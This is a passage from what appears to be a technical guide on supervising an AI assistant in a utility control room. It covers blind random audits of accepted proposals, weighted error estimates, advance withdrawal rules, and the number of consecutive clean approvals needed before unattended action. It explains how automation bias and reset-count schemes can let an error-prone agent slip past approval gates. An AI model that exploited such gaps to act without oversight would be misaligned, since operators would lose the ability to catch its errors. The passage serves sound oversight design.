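The system goes back to the silent trial whenever the model version, prompt, temperature, matching rule or list of actions changes. The old version can stay in use while the new one runs silently on the same cases.

#### Auditing the accepted cases

The checks that operators already make on deferred cases can't be used to monitor the error rate of accepted cases. In the thousand overloads, the ten-of-ten rule deferred 500 cases, 140 of which had wrong majority answers, and accepted 10 unanimous wrong answers. If a new shared cause of error raised the number of unanimous wrong answers from 10 to 30, the results from deferred cases could remain unchanged.

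Counting how often operators override a proposal doesn't solve this, because the count includes only the errors they notice, and automation bias makes them miss others. The software should select cases at random before it shows the proposals, and an auditor has to examine the ones operators accept. The auditor should work out the right action without seeing the assistant's proposal.

At 60 percent coverage, the hypothetical shift has 300 accepted cases, so auditing 5 percent of them means 15 audits per shift. If the true selective risk is 2 percent, the chance of finding at least one error is only 26 percent in one shift's audits but 95 percent over ten shifts. At 2.4 minutes each, 15 audits take 36 minutes, and they shouldn't fall to the operator who already has 200 reviews.

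Auditors need to check a larger share of rare but dangerous cases than of routine ones. In an example by Jarmak, 20 of 1,000 items are defective. A random sample of 100 contains about two of them, so a single missed defect changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. When auditors check more of the rare cases, they need to weight each group's error rate by its share of accepted cases to estimate the overall rate. Suppose a shift has 270 routine accepted cases and 30 from a storm. Auditors check ten of each and find no errors in the routine cases and two in the storm cases. The raw error rate is 10 percent, but the weighted estimate for the shift is $0.9\times0+0.1\times0.2$, or 2 percent. Auditors should investigate the 20 percent error rate in the storm cases separately.

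Drift alarms, which might track how often the assistant proposes each action, should trigger extra audits. Regular audits are still needed because errors can rise without setting off an alarm.

#### Deciding in advance when to stop

Engineers should write the withdrawal rule before launch, while nobody is attached to the system. With a 1 percent risk target, they could withdraw the assistant after four errors in a block of 100 audits. This rule would lead to withdrawal in about 2 percent of blocks if the true risk was 1 percent, and in 74 percent if it was 5 percent. After a single severe error, they should immediately suspend the kind of action involved.

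The software has to enforce the decision. Jarmak notes that a review can record a rejection without blocking the action. Engineers can test this by rejecting a harmless proposal in the simulator and checking that the action doesn't run.

The control room must also be able to work without the assistant. If turning it off sends all 500 recommendations to one operator, the operator has 58 seconds for each, and managers will find reasons to leave the system on. A utility needs reserve staff or a list of recommendations it can safely drop. Operators also need regular practice in resolving overloads without the assistant.

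### Counting clean runs before unattended action

Someone will eventually suggest that the software stop asking for approval of a routine action, such as requesting a new sensor reading. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026), which describes software that decides whether an AI agent's computer commands need a person's approval, gives a formula for how many consecutive approvals this should take. It is the same formula used to certify a threshold on error-free cases: $N=\ln\delta/\ln(1-\epsilon)$, rounded up, where $\epsilon$ is the highest tolerable failure rate and $\delta$ is 0.05 for 95 percent confidence. At that confidence, ten clean runs, a common informal standard, can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9 percent. In the paper's scheme, each rejection resets the count to zero, so reaching $N$ consecutive approvals can take far more than $N$ approvals in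 total. The last column gives the expected number for an agent whose true failure rate is exactly $\epsilon$.

| Tolerable failure rate | Clean runs needed | Expected approvals at the limit |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 29 | 202 |
| 5% | 59 | 392 |
| 2% | 149 | 965 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 3,807 |

Better agents qualify sooner. With a 5 percent limit, an agent that fails 0.5 percent of the time needs about 69 approvals on average. But restarting the count after each failure weakens the guarantee, because it amounts to repeating a test until the agent passes. An agent that fails 10 percent of the time would eventually achieve 59 clean runs in a row, after about 5,000 approvals on average. A utility should instead test a fixed number of cases or limit the number of attempts.

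Taneja and Weber's most important caveat is that the approvals measure the failure rate under review, while the utility needs the failure rate without it. They know of no way to get the second from the approval record alone. Automation bias makes this worse, because the less carefully reviewers check, the sooner the software stops requiring their approval. Suppose an agent is wrong 10 percent of the time. Its chance of getting through 59 runs at the first attempt is 0.2 percent if reviewers catch every error, about 5 percent if they catch half, and 100 percent if they approve everything.

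Counting only blind audits would remove the effect of reviewers' carelessness from the figures. The two conditions would still differ, because operators who correct early mistakes keep the grid out of situations that the software would reach on its own.

Even when the bound on the failure rate per action is sound, failures add up over many actions. At a rate of 0.5 percent, 1,000 unattended actions would include about five failures, with a 99.3 percent chance of at least one. Repeated actions on the same equipment also tend to fail together, so $N$ is a minimum. Taneja and Weber, whose company sells the software, never allow 13 of the software's 33 classes of action to run unattended, however long the clean record. These include destructive commands and changes to access rights. For the control-room assistant, they should also include disconnecting customers.
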